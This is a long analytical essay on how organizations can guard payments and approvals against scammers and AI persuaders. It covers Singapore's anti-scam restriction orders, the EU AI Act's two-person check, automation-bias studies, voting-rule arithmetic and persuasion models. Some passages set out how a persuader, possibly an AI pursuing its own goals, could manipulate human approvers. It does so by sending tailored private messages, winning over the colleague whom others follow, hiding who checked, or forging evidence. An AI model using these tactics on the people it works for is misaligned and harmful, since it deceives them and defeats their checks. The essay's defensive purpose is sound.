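The main reason was that bank security did not address scams in which victims made the transfers themselves. These accounted for 86% of reported scams and 94% of losses in the first nine months of 2024, according to *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025). Sun, then a minister of state for home affairs, described a 33-year-old man who met a scammer on a dating platform and put $200,000 into a fake investment. Banks and police both told him he was being scammed, but he did not believe them and asked his parents for a loan to invest more. Neither the banks nor the police then had the legal power to stop such transfers.

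The Protection from Scams Act 2025 gave police the power to issue restriction orders to banks from 1 July 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out the conditions. A police officer must reasonably believe that someone will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, and police may use it only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed.

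An order blocks cash machine use, all access to credit and transfers out of the person's accounts. By default it goes to Singapore's seven major retail banks. It lasts up to 30 days, and police may extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. During that time the person can apply to the police for money to cover daily expenses and bills.

This is a hard limit, and any exception needs a police officer as the second person. It also creates a delay, which police use to gather evidence, bring in relatives and try to change the person's mind.

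Police have rarely used the power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026 and 18 by 30 June 2026, while Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026. The orders therefore explain little of the fall in scams, and Sun had told parliament not to expect the law to reduce the total significantly. Persuasion evidently still works on most victims whom the police reach. The Singapore Police Force estimates that intervening while people were being scammed prevented at least S$127 million of losses in those six months.

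The outcomes for the first 12 people show how persistent the remaining beliefs can be. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that police lifted one order because the person was no longer at risk, two lapsed at the legal maximum of six months, and nine were still in force. Three completed orders are far too few to estimate a success rate, and even the orders that lapsed may have kept people's savings from scammers while they lasted. But the delay the manufacturer imposed on its clerk would have been far too short for these people.

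#### The objection from autonomy

About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the proposals. A minority objected that the powers were intrusive and that the state should respect people's choices about their own money. The government replied partly that scams also hurt others, since relatives and sometimes public funds support the victims afterward. It also pointed to the safeguards. Sun gave the example of a victim who agrees to let a trusted sibling monitor transactions through a joint account, in which case police might not issue an order.

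That answer is reasonable for the cases Sun described, where the person wants to marry someone or invest in a company that does not exist. Stopping the payment does not override what the person wants, because the payment cannot achieve it. The argument would be much weaker for an unwise but real investment, or a gift to a real friend whom the family dislikes. Sun accepted something like this distinction and said that police would need "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offense where the victim knew the other party in real life.

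Two features of the law are harder to defend. Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, who heads the force that issued the order, and the order stays in effect during the appeal. The law also restricts more than it needs to. Ten of the first 12 people under orders had to ask for money for daily expenses, and police approved their requests. A member of parliament asked about alternatives such as transaction limits, which would spare people from applying for each withdrawal. The ministry replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly and that it would not make this a priority.

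People can also restrict themselves in advance, which raises no such objection. Money Lock, offered by banks in Singapore, lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked up close to S$49 billion. The service mainly limits losses if a criminal gets into an account. A customer who is determined to pay a scammer can still unlock the money, but having to do so slows the decision. Singapore's state pension savings scheme, the CPF, lets members name up to two trusted people who receive copies of notices about important transactions. These contacts can raise the alarm but cannot block a transaction.

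The restriction orders also have gaps. They apply only to banks, and Sun acknowledged that scammers could turn to cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance firms and electronic wallets. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), introduced in August 2026, provides for separate orders that disable accounts with such firms when police suspect a link to a scam. A more basic gap is that the 2025 law defines a scammer as a person who communicates with the victim to commit a scam offense. That definition seems not to cover an AI system that pursues its own goals by persuading someone to give money away, with no criminal involved, or a chatbot whose bad advice is legal.

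### Two people for a biometric match in the EU

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a two-person check when one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, is used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The term covers a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd, but not a phone that unlocks for its owner.

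The European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organization using such a system from acting or making a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. For example, if a stadium's system flags a visitor as someone with a ban, a guard acting alone cannot lawfully turn the visitor away based on that match.

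The law requires two people because a wrong match has significant consequences for the person concerned, according to its introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The text also allows the system's operator to be one of the two, so in practice the rule may add only one person to those already involved.

A wide exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This is understandable when police are following a suspect through a station and no second reviewer is available. But a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check for the people with the most to lose.

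The rule does not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment to *Article 113* moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Article 14 treats stopping differently from acting, much as the manufacturer should. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output or halt it, and the law does not require a second person to agree first. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. This is sensible, because the two people verifying a match will both start with a screen showing that the system has found one.

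### Whether a second person catches the mistake

All these rules assume that the second person will notice something the first one missed. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the aviation psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this assumption. They compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks where automated devices monitored a system and gave directions. Sometimes the devices failed to report a problem, and a person who relied on them would miss it, which psychologists call an omission error. At other times the devices gave a direction that other instruments contradicted, and a person who followed it made a commission error.

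The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the devices had not reported (omission errors) and to follow wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing.

The result on training is encouraging for the EU rule, because acting on a false match is a commission error, and training might help the two people verifying the match avoid it. The manufacturer has more reason to worry about omissions. If its AI assistant summarizes the supplier's file and leaves out that the bank details changed on Thursday, neither the clerk nor the manager sees a warning, and telling them to be careful may not help. A better remedy is probably to require the second approver to look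 up a fixed list of facts in the original records, including the date of the last change to the account.

Removing automation can also lead to mistakes. *Automation*, a report for NASA on the same line of research, compared people doing the same tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid made people prone to omission errors, but their accuracy across all events was higher with it (88.7%) than without it (83.7%). An organization that banned AI assistants from its approval process might therefore miss more ordinary mistakes. It could instead let only one of the two approvers use the assistant, although the experiments did not test that arrangement.

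These results are evidence against adding a second person who looks at the same display, but weaker evidence about other kinds of checks. The crews worked together on one task, whereas two approvers can work separately from different records. The devices also weren't designed to deceive anyone. A persuader that knows there are two approvers can prepare a story for each, or supply a fake second person, as fraudsters did on a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup.

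#### When both approvers gain

Anti-corruption policies often rely on the four-eyes principle, another name for dual authorization. Jan Schickora tested it in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a standard bribery game in which a player in the role of an official can accept a payment for a decision that harms others. Officials who decided in pairs were more corrupt than those who decided alone. Schickora also found that in the partners' messages to each other, arguments about making money tended to prevail over arguments about the harm to other people.

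Unlike someone who is deceived, a bribed official knows what is going on. The finance manager gains nothing from paying a fraudster, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the manager to approve the payment. It is more relevant when an AI persuader offers something that both approvers want. Two sales managers who share a bonus may agree too easily when an assistant tells them that a risky customer is safe, and each can give the other reasons to believe it. An organization can reduce this danger by choosing a second approver whose pay does not depend on the answer. It can also have the two approvers record their decisions before they talk.

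#### When each person relies on the other

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on security at nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against simply adding people. He argued that extra guards can make a site less safe in three ways, even though an attacker has to get past more of them. Every additional guard is another insider who might help an attacker. Guards may also become less careful because each assumes somebody else is watching. And managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

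Sagan's argument rests on organization theory and past failures, not a controlled experiment, so a company cannot use it to estimate how much care it would lose by adding an approver. But each danger has a close equivalent in the $2 million transfer. Each person who can change bank details is another person a persuader can approach, so it is a mistake to give many people that power just to have backups. The manager may also sign on the assumption that the clerk has checked, while the clerk submits the payment assuming the manager will. Giving each of them a separate question, and recording who answered it, makes it harder for them to rely on each other in this way.

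The third danger is that dual authorization may make the company's managers feel safe enough to loosen other safeguards. They may raise the payment limit from $100,000 to $2 million or drop the call to the supplier. If the second approver then catches only a few of the clerk's mistakes, the company could lose more money than it did when one person signed for everything.

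## How many must agree, and under what voting rule

A company that adds a second required approver and then loosens its other safeguards is relying on the pair to stop enough bad requests. Suppose, as before, that the persuader fools any one approver with probability p = 0.2. If the approvers err independently, it fools both with probability p², or 4%.

For larger groups, the result depends on the voting rule. Under a k-of-n rule, at least k of the n members must approve, so the persuader wins if it fools at least k of them. The probability that it wins is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) over every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The last column of the table assumes that each approver also wrongly refuses 5% of good requests.

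| Rule | Bad requests approved if p = 0.2 | Bad requests approved if p = 0.6 | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 36% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 7.8% | 22.6% |

A majority vote of five people approves more bad requests than two approvers who must both agree, even though it takes up three more people's time. The persuader can try all five and needs to fool only three. If it fools each person 60% of the time, the majority approves a bad request 68% of the time, more often than one person deciding alone.

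The French mathematician Condorcet published a famous argument for majority voting, the jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, illustrate the theorem with voters who are each right 55% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The effect reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a persuader can make each voter wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

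A value of 0.6 is plausible. People switched to harmful financial options at roughly that rate in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, though some would have switched with a neutral AI too. An organization that suspects its members are this easy to fool should not rely on a majority vote.

Unanimity doesn't have this weakness. If members err independently, each extra required approver lowers the chance of approving a bad request, however gullible the members are. But any one member can block a good request. Requiring four of five approvals is a good compromise when p, each member's chance of approving a bad request, is low, because it stops about as many bad requests as three of three and refuses far fewer good ones. At p = 0.6, it is clearly less secure than three of three.

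Whether a second approver is worth having depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Moving from one approver to two cuts the chance of approving a bad request by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of refusing a good one by about 4.8 points. If one request in 500 is fraudulent, the second approver is worthwhile when a fraud costs more than about 150 times as much as a wrongful refusal, ignoring the approver's time. The average loss in Singapore's cases of business email compromise was S$219,000. For a second approver to be worthwhile at that loss, a wrongful refusal would have to cost less than about S$1,500. For many payments, a wrongful refusal means a phone call and a day's delay.

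### Shared mistakes and repeated attempts

Approvers are rarely independent, since they may, for example, consult the same AI assistant. If a persuader fools each of two approvers with probability p, and their mistakes have correlation r, it fools both with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if the persuader always fools both or neither. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the probability of fooling both is 12%, compared with 4% for independent approvers. Once the persuader has fooled one of them, its chance of fooling the other is 60% instead of 20%.

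Correlation also weakens the benefit of training. With r = 0.5, halving each person's error rate cuts the pair's failure rate from 12% to 5.5%, whereas with independent errors it would cut the rate to a quarter. In the worst case, some attempts exploit a common cause that misleads everyone. If one attempt in ten does, no number of approvers can bring the failure rate below 10%.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for economies of AI agents, had committees of up to seven AI models, drawn from a pool of eight, vote on the same 120 requests. The number of approvals that fell below a reference standard ranged from 19 to 67 for single models and from 42 to 50 for majority votes in committees of seven. The median was 44 or 45 at every size. A larger committee therefore protected against picking an unusually bad model but did not improve on a typical one, as one would expect if the models tend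 to err on the same requests. The range narrowed partly because any two committees of seven drawn from eight models share at least six members.

An AI persuader can also easily make repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 87% (1 − 0.96^50). Requiring three independent approvers lowers the persuader's chance to 33%.

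Acting on refusals can do more than adding approvers. Suppose the pair approves a bad request 4% of the time, and each refusal has an even chance of leading someone to investigate and shut the persuader out. Even with unlimited attempts, the persuader's chance of succeeding is then 0.04 / (1 − 0.96 × 0.5), or 7.7%. So approvers should report a suspicious request as well as refuse it, and the system should not let the requester quietly resubmit it to someone else.

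The same arithmetic is a reason to name the approvers in advance. If any two of ten managers can approve a payment, and the persuader can approach all ten, it fools at least two of them 62% of the time, compared with 4% when two named managers must both approve. Another solution is to have the system pick an approver at random after the request arrives. A persuader that has already won over one of the ten managers would then get that manager only one time in ten.

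### Persuading the member who persuades the rest

The calculations so far treat approvers as interchangeable, but a capable persuader would find out who listens to whom. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project and decides which members see the evidence.

Each member gains G if the project suits her and loses L if it doesn't. She initially thinks it suits her with probability p. This p measures how favorable she is, not how easily someone can fool her. Refusing is worth zero. Approving without looking is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If the sponsor gives her the file, she can spend effort c to learn whether the project suits her and approve only if it does, which is worth pG − c on average. Comparing these values gives three thresholds.

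- Below c/G, she refuses and will not even read the file.
- Between c/G and L/(G + L), she refuses unless she has the file, in which case she investigates.
- Between L/(G + L) and 1 − c/L, she would investigate if she had the file, but approves without it.
- Above 1 − c/L, she approves without reading the file even if she has it.

Suppose G and L are both 1 and c is 0.1, so the thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A finance director and a lawyer must both approve the project. The director thinks it suits her with probability 0.6, and the lawyer thinks it suits him with probability 0.4.

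If the lawyer's and director's interests are independent, the lawyer learns nothing useful from the director's approval, so the sponsor has to let the lawyer investigate. The director signs without looking, and the project passes 40% of the time.

Now suppose their interests are nested, so that any project that suits the lawyer also suits the director. The sponsor gives the file only to the director. If she investigates and approves, the lawyer raises his estimate of the probability that the project suits him to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Because that is above 0.5, he signs without reading anything, and the project passes 60% of the time. In a third of those cases it harms him. This is a persuasion cascade, in which winning over one member leads others to agree without examining the matter.

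The lawyer gains on average from following the director, so doing so is not foolish, although he would gain more by investigating himself. Their interests don't have to match perfectly. Caillaud and Tirole describe partial agreement as a mixture, in which interests are nested with some probability and independent otherwise. In this example, a cascade works if the probability of nesting is at least 0.375.

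A more enthusiastic director can be less useful to the sponsor, because her approval does less to persuade the skeptics. If she started with a probability of 0.85, her approval would raise the lawyer's probability only to 0.47, because she would have liked most projects anyway. He would insist on investigating, and the chance of approval would fall back to 40%. Above 0.9, she would not read the file.

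In a larger committee, the voting rule changes whom the sponsor should approach. For example, a committee might have five members with nested interests and probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Under majority rule, the project always passes because three members already approve without looking. If four must agree, the sponsor has to win over the member at 0.4. An endorsement from the member at 0.8 raises that probability to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which is just enough. The project then passes 80% of the time, provided the others can see who investigated. Under unanimity, the sponsor also needs the member at 0.3, who would not follow either of the two most favorable members. The sponsor therefore gives the file to the member at 0.6, and approval falls to 60%.

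Caillaud and Tirole use the term "informational pivot" for the person the sponsor should approach, who is often neither the most hostile member nor the one with the deciding vote. An organization that wants to protect a committee should find out whose judgment the others follow and take particular care over what reaches that person. If the lawyer follows the finance director, a persuader who deceives the director gets both signatures, so r is close to 1. The lawyer can avoid this by checking something the director did not.

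#### How another veto can help the persuader

Caillaud and Tirole showed that requiring one more person to agree can make approval easier if looking at a proposal takes effort.

With the same costs, suppose a single decision-maker thinks the project has a 9% chance of suiting her. Her expected gain from investigating is 0.09, less than the effort of 0.1, so she never reads the file and the project never passes. Now suppose there is a second member, who also has a veto and thinks the project has a 15% chance of suiting him. Their interests are nested, so any project that suits her also suits him. He finds the file worth reading. If he approves, her probability rises to 0.09/0.15, or 60%, and she signs, so the project now passes 15% of the time.

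Something similar could happen in an office. A busy manager who ignores all unfamiliar requests is accidentally a good defense against a persuader. If a junior colleague reads the requests first, the manager may start signing whatever the colleague passes on.

The sponsor can do even better by keeping members unsure who has investigated. Suppose two members have identical interests, and each initially sees a 40% chance that the project is good for them. If one investigates and the other knows it, the project passes 40% of the time. Now suppose that half of the time the sponsor secretly picks one member at random to investigate, and the other half of the time asks both to approve without investigating. A member who isn't asked to investigate thinks it likely enough that the other one has, and approves. The project then passes 70% of the time, although it is good for them only 40% of the time.

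Caillaud and Tirole point out that this trick fails if the members can talk before they vote, because they would discover that neither had looked. A simple defense is for each approver to ask the other, "Did you check this yourself?"

### Why a strict member improves the evidence

In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor decides who sees the evidence. Other economists have studied a persuader who decides what evidence exists, for example by choosing which test to run or which questions a report will answer. In that case, the voting rule also affects how much the group learns.

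*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely situations, a, b and c. A proposal gives voter A a gain of 1.1 in situation a and a loss of 1 in the other two. Voters B and C face the same amounts, but B gains only in b and C only in c. With no further evidence, each expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three reject the proposal.

A politician then runs a test that rules out one of the false situations. If the test rules out c, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes and the proposal has a majority. If it rules out b, A and C approve, and if it rules out a, B and C do. Although the politician tells the truth and the voters reason correctly, the proposal always passes and leaves every voter on average 0.3 worse off than if the politician had provided no evidence.

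Requiring unanimity would have prevented this, because no evidence could make all three want the proposal at once. More generally, under unanimity no voter is worse off on average with the politician's evidence than without it. Under simple majority rule, the evidence never makes a majority of voters better off and may make a majority worse off.

Alonso and Câmara also proved a stronger result for members who would all agree on the decision once they knew the facts, and who agree on which facts make the proposal better. Every such member prefers unanimity to any weaker rule, because the politician has to run a more revealing test to win the last vote. The case for unanimity is weaker when members' interests conflict, since it may block proposals that would benefit most of them.

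A special case of the model in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of being good, and is good or bad for everyone alike. A lenient member loses as much from a bad project as she gains from a good one. A strict member loses nine times as much, so he wants to be 90% sure the project is good. If the lenient member decides alone, the persuader can design evidence that gets all good projects and 25% of bad ones approved. If the strict member must agree too, all good projects still pass but only 2.8% of bad ones do, so the lenient member benefits from his strictness without doing anything herself.

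In Bardhi and Guo's model, extra members with a veto never help the persuader. Caillaud and Tirole's result differs, and Bardhi and Guo attribute the difference to the effort of investigating, which their own model leaves out. An organization can therefore make extra approvers safer by making checks easier, for instance by putting the original contract on the approval screen.

In their model, when each member sees evidence only about her own concerns, the persuader sometimes tells the strictest member the full truth about hers. The others then rely on her to stop bad projects, so the persuader can mislead them more often. Bardhi and Guo call such a member an information guard. In one of their examples, the strictest of three members never approves a project that is bad for her, while the other two receive a recommendation to approve in 61% and 64% of the cases that are bad for them. An approver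 can therefore find every claim in her own area accurate while her colleagues are misled about theirs.

A group could in principle do better than unanimity by promising to reject any proposal that comes with incomplete evidence. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep the promise, because a majority would want to approve once the evidence was good enough, even if incomplete. An organization can keep such a promise more easily, because its payment software can block a payment until someone has entered the result of the call to the supplier.

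### Private and public messages

An AI persuader can hold a different conversation with every member of a group. How much this helps depends heavily on the voting rule.

In *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, Castiglioni and Gatti (2020) construct a case with seven voters in which this decides the outcome. There are three equally likely situations. Three pairs of voters each gain 0.5 from the persuader's candidate in one situation and lose 1 in the other two, while the seventh voter always gains. The persuader needs four votes.

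In every situation, the persuader privately recommends the candidate to the three voters who would gain and to one of the other four, picked at random. A voter in the first pair always gets the recommendation in her good situation and gets it a quarter of the time in each bad one. When she gets it, there is a two in three chance that she is in her good situation, so she expects to break even by voting for the candidate. She follows the advice, as do the other three voters who get it, and the candidate always wins.

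If everyone hears the same message, the candidate never wins. The persuader would need the votes of at least two pairs, and each pair would have to be at least two-thirds sure of a different situation, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than one.

Gradwohl and colleagues show how private messages can reverse the jury theorem's result. In their model, each voter has a private hint about whether A or B is better, and the hint is right 55% of the time. A social media platform that favors A always sends the message "A is better" when that is true. When B is better, it sends each voter the truth with probability 30% and otherwise sends "A is better". A voter whose hint pointed to B but who receives "A is better" still thinks A is slightly more likely (54%), even though she knows how the platform works. If B is better, a voter deciding alone is right 30% of the time,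 but in a large electorate about 70% vote for A, so the majority is almost always wrong.

In this model, the platform loses its power over the result once voters' own information is more than about 71% accurate (√2/2), because it cannot win over enough voters who already lean toward B. This is another reason to choose approvers who know the subject. Between two-thirds and 71%, the platform can win only with messages whose errors favor the side it opposes, so looking for messages that push one way would not reliably expose it.

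Bardhi and Guo found that when approval must be unanimous, private messages give the persuader no advantage over public ones. Each member's approval matters only if everyone else approves too, so she reasons as if the others had also received a recommendation to approve. They also showed that under any rule that requires less than unanimity, a persuader with full control over private messages can make approval certain.

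A group that votes by majority should therefore pool what its members have heard before it decides. This would expose the scheme with seven voters, because the list of who received which recommendation reveals the true situation. But pooling is not a complete defense, since the politician in Alonso and Câmara's example got the proposal through with messages that everyone could see.

The best private messages can also be easier for a persuader to find than the best public ones. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) proved in *Persuading Voters* that a computer can find the best set of private messages efficiently. For public messages, they proved that no efficient method can even come close to the best in every case, unless P equals NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. The result for public messages concerns the worst case as elections grow, so it gives little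 protection to a committee of three, where a persuader can try many possibilities.

### Giving one demanding person the decision

If most of the protection under unanimity comes from the strictest member, the others may be unnecessary. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) proves something close to this. In its model, a lobbyist wants a policy to pass whether it is good or bad and chooses what public evidence to produce. Members can then spend resources investigating privately, and they vote at the same time. In this setting, no rule for simultaneous voting beats giving the whole decision to the strictest member.

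This is the member who needs the most certainty to approve without investigating further. Suppose again that the policy has a 20% chance of being good, and that she needs to be 90% sure it is. The lobbyist gains nothing by giving her less information, since she would then investigate the rest herself. So he produces evidence that either proves the policy bad or leaves her exactly 90% sure it is good. Good policies always pass, 2.8% of bad ones do, and nobody investigates further.

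A committee does no better than the sole decider, even though its members can investigate for themselves. Evidence that makes the most demanding member 90% sure also satisfies everyone else. If each member expects the others to accept it, none of them has a reason to investigate further. The lobbyist can therefore always use this evidence to get the policy through as often as under the sole decider, whatever the voting rule. He will offer different evidence only if it gets the policy through more often, and since good policies already always pass, the additional approvals must be of bad ones.

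Akkar states two assumptions that the proof needs. The first is that when members could reasonably behave in several ways, they behave in the way that suits the lobbyist best. If members instead expect their colleagues to investigate, they may have reason to do so too, and a committee could then learn more. The second is that the lobbyist can design any evidence he likes. In a counterexample, he has only two tests to choose from and the policy is as likely to be good as bad. The more demanding member then approves 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones, while a more lenient member approves all the good ones but blocks only a third of the bad, so neither is better in every respect.

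When a company is deciding what to buy from a pushy but honest supplier, a hard-to-please engineer may get better information from the supplier than a committee would, and use less staff time.

### What happens when the evidence is false

All these models of persuasion assume that members draw correct conclusions from what they hear and that the evidence is genuine. In them, a lobbyist may choose a convenient test, but he cannot forge its result, and members know how he chose it.

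Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, dropped the assumption that the persuader reports honestly. Their persuader openly chooses a test, sees the result in private and can then lie about it. When several people must agree, the persuader still only has to satisfy the one least likely to accept, as in the models with honest reporting. But the people deciding know which test took place and why the persuader might lie, so they discount the report, which someone fooled by a cloned voice would not know to do.

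A high standard of evidence offers little protection against a forgery. Suppose the strict member wants to be 90% sure that a supplier's bank details are right, and the persuader sends a fake bank letter that would make anyone who believed it 99% sure. He approves as readily as a lenient colleague would. To be protected, he must be able to detect the fake, and a high standard doesn't guarantee that he can. A persuader that impairs his judgment, by wearing him down or gaining his trust over several weeks, may also lower his standard.

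A sole decider is a single point of failure. Suppose the most demanding member of a group is also the hardest to fool, and a deceptive persuader gets a bad request past him 10% of the time, compared with 20% for each of his colleagues. If he decides alone and the persuader can make 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one bad request through. If one colleague must also approve and errs independently of him, the persuader's chance of success falls to 2% for a single attempt and 64% over 50 attempts.

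Two average approvers who each err 20% of the time do better than one excellent checker who errs 10% of the time only if their mistakes are fairly independent. If a bad decision gets through only when both approvers err, their failure rate is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their errors. This rate exceeds 10% once r is above about 0.38. An organization whose staff all rely on the same sources may therefore be safer with one excellent checker than with two average ones.

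Keeping the demanding member's veto and requiring a second person to agree as well is safer still. If the second person's presence does not make him less careful, the pair cannot be fooled more often than he would be alone, even if their mistakes overlap completely. He still forces an honest persuader to produce better evidence, and a dishonest one must also fool the second person. However, the second person will sometimes refuse a good request.

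For an irreversible payment or deletion, that drawback is usually acceptable, and requiring two or three named approvers to agree unanimously is a sensible default. Requiring four of five makes more sense if refusing a good request would do serious harm and the members are hard to fool. A simple majority suits decisions such as choosing an office or a job candidate, where errors in either direction do about the same harm, but only if the persuader cannot reach most of the voters.

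## Consulting colleagues before acting

Voting rules can stop a persuaded employee from acting, but they don't change the employee's mind. Talking to a colleague might also correct the belief. The colleague may know something the employee doesn't, the employee may notice a weak point while justifying the decision, or the colleague's doubts may make it feel acceptable to refuse. Whom the employee should consult, if anyone, depends on which of these helps most. If new information matters, the employee should talk to someone who knows the subject. If justifying the decision is enough, the employee could write a memo alone. If people mainly need permission to refuse, almost anyone willing to disagree would do.

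### Why a colleague might see what the employee missed

The best-known theoretical case for asking a colleague comes from the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' claims. People defending an opinion look mostly for points in its favor, but they quickly find objections to someone else's. On this view, a payments clerk who reconsiders a transfer alone will mostly think of reasons to make it, and a colleague who hears those reasons will notice the flaws sooner.

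In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in some experiments the success rate in groups reached 80%. Transcripts showed that most participants changed their answer only after someone convinced them it was wrong, so they were not just copying whoever seemed cleverest.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but says that people now also use it to reflect and to make important decisions. If so, a careful employee should sometimes catch a mistake alone. The commentary *Reasoning as a lie detection device* proposes instead that people argue to advertise how well they detect lies and errors, and that better shared knowledge is at best a side effect. A colleague with that motive would be useful for defending against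 manipulation, but might also find fault with honest requests.

Another objection is that the evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad is circular. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students who would have to take a proposed exam responded much more to strong arguments for it than to weak ones. But the researchers had no independent standard of strength and had chosen the arguments by pretesting them, as a commentary printed just before Weber and Johnson's *Query theory* pointed out. People may only be good at recognizing arguments that most people find convincing, and an AI can produce those, as the misleading AI in Costello and colleagues' experiments did.

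When the fake supplier called, the clerk was already judging someone else's argument, and accepted it. A colleague must therefore have some other advantage, such as knowing other facts, not having felt the caller's pressure, or having no decision to defend. The Wason puzzle also has a provably correct answer that a group can recognize once someone explains it, whereas discussion alone can't prove that auditors have frozen a bank account.

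Justifying a decision without a listener seems to help little, so a "reason" box on a payment form is a poor substitute for a conversation. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) asked 111 college students to rate the truth of four news stories on a six-point scale. For each story, the students then either wrote down reasons for and against it or discussed it for up to six minutes in groups of three, and rated it again. Accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After writing alone it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could have been chance. The experiment used only two false stories, and the difference between talking and writing barely reached statistical significance. But Carbone and colleagues also cite work by Trouche and others in which only 5% of people changed their answer to a reasoning problem after justifying it.

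### When talking beats counting votes

In 2015, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested whether groups detect lies better than individuals. People watched videos of speakers and judged whether each statement was true, either alone or after discussion in a group of three. In the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). In a second experiment, with different statements and nearly twice as many people, groups were right 60.3% of the time and individuals 53.6%. For high-stakes lies, taken from a British game show with prizes of up to about £100,000, groups were right only 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%.

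Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that the groups' advantage in the first experiment came almost entirely from catching lies. Groups caught 63.9% of them and individuals caught 51.2%. Klein and Epley also pooled the judgments of three people who had not spoken to each other. These artificial groups were right only 54% of the time, so the real groups must have gained from talking.

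Group discussion is not always more accurate than a majority vote. In an experiment at Stanford University, 40 groups of three students and 124 students working alone judged whether social media posts were true. The groups recognized 89.5% of the false posts and the individuals 82.1%, but there was no reliable difference on true posts. When the researchers simulated majority votes among students who had worked alone, the majority recognized 90.1% of the false posts.

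*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) helps explain the difference. In this experiment, 250 students in groups of five judged factual statements and politicians' claims by majority vote, with or without up to three minutes of online chat beforehand. The table compares the results with those of the other two experiments.

| Task | Individuals correct | Votes or judgments pooled without discussion | Groups after discussion |
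|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting lies on video | 54% | 54% | 62% |
| Judging social media posts | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Hard statements | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Medium statements | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Easy statements | 77% | 92% | 83% |

Discussion did better than pooling when individuals were right about half the time or less, and worse when most of them were right (though the difference for social media posts could have been chance). The voting formula from the previous section accounts for the results without discussion. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, but five who are each right 33% of the time produce one only 20% of the time. Discussion made the groups in Burdea and Woon's experiment less like independent voters, which helped when voting would have amplified a shared error and hurt when it would have corrected individual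 mistakes.

If an AI persuader has fooled most of a group, the group's members should talk before they vote. Even so, the groups that discussed hard statements were wrong more often than right.

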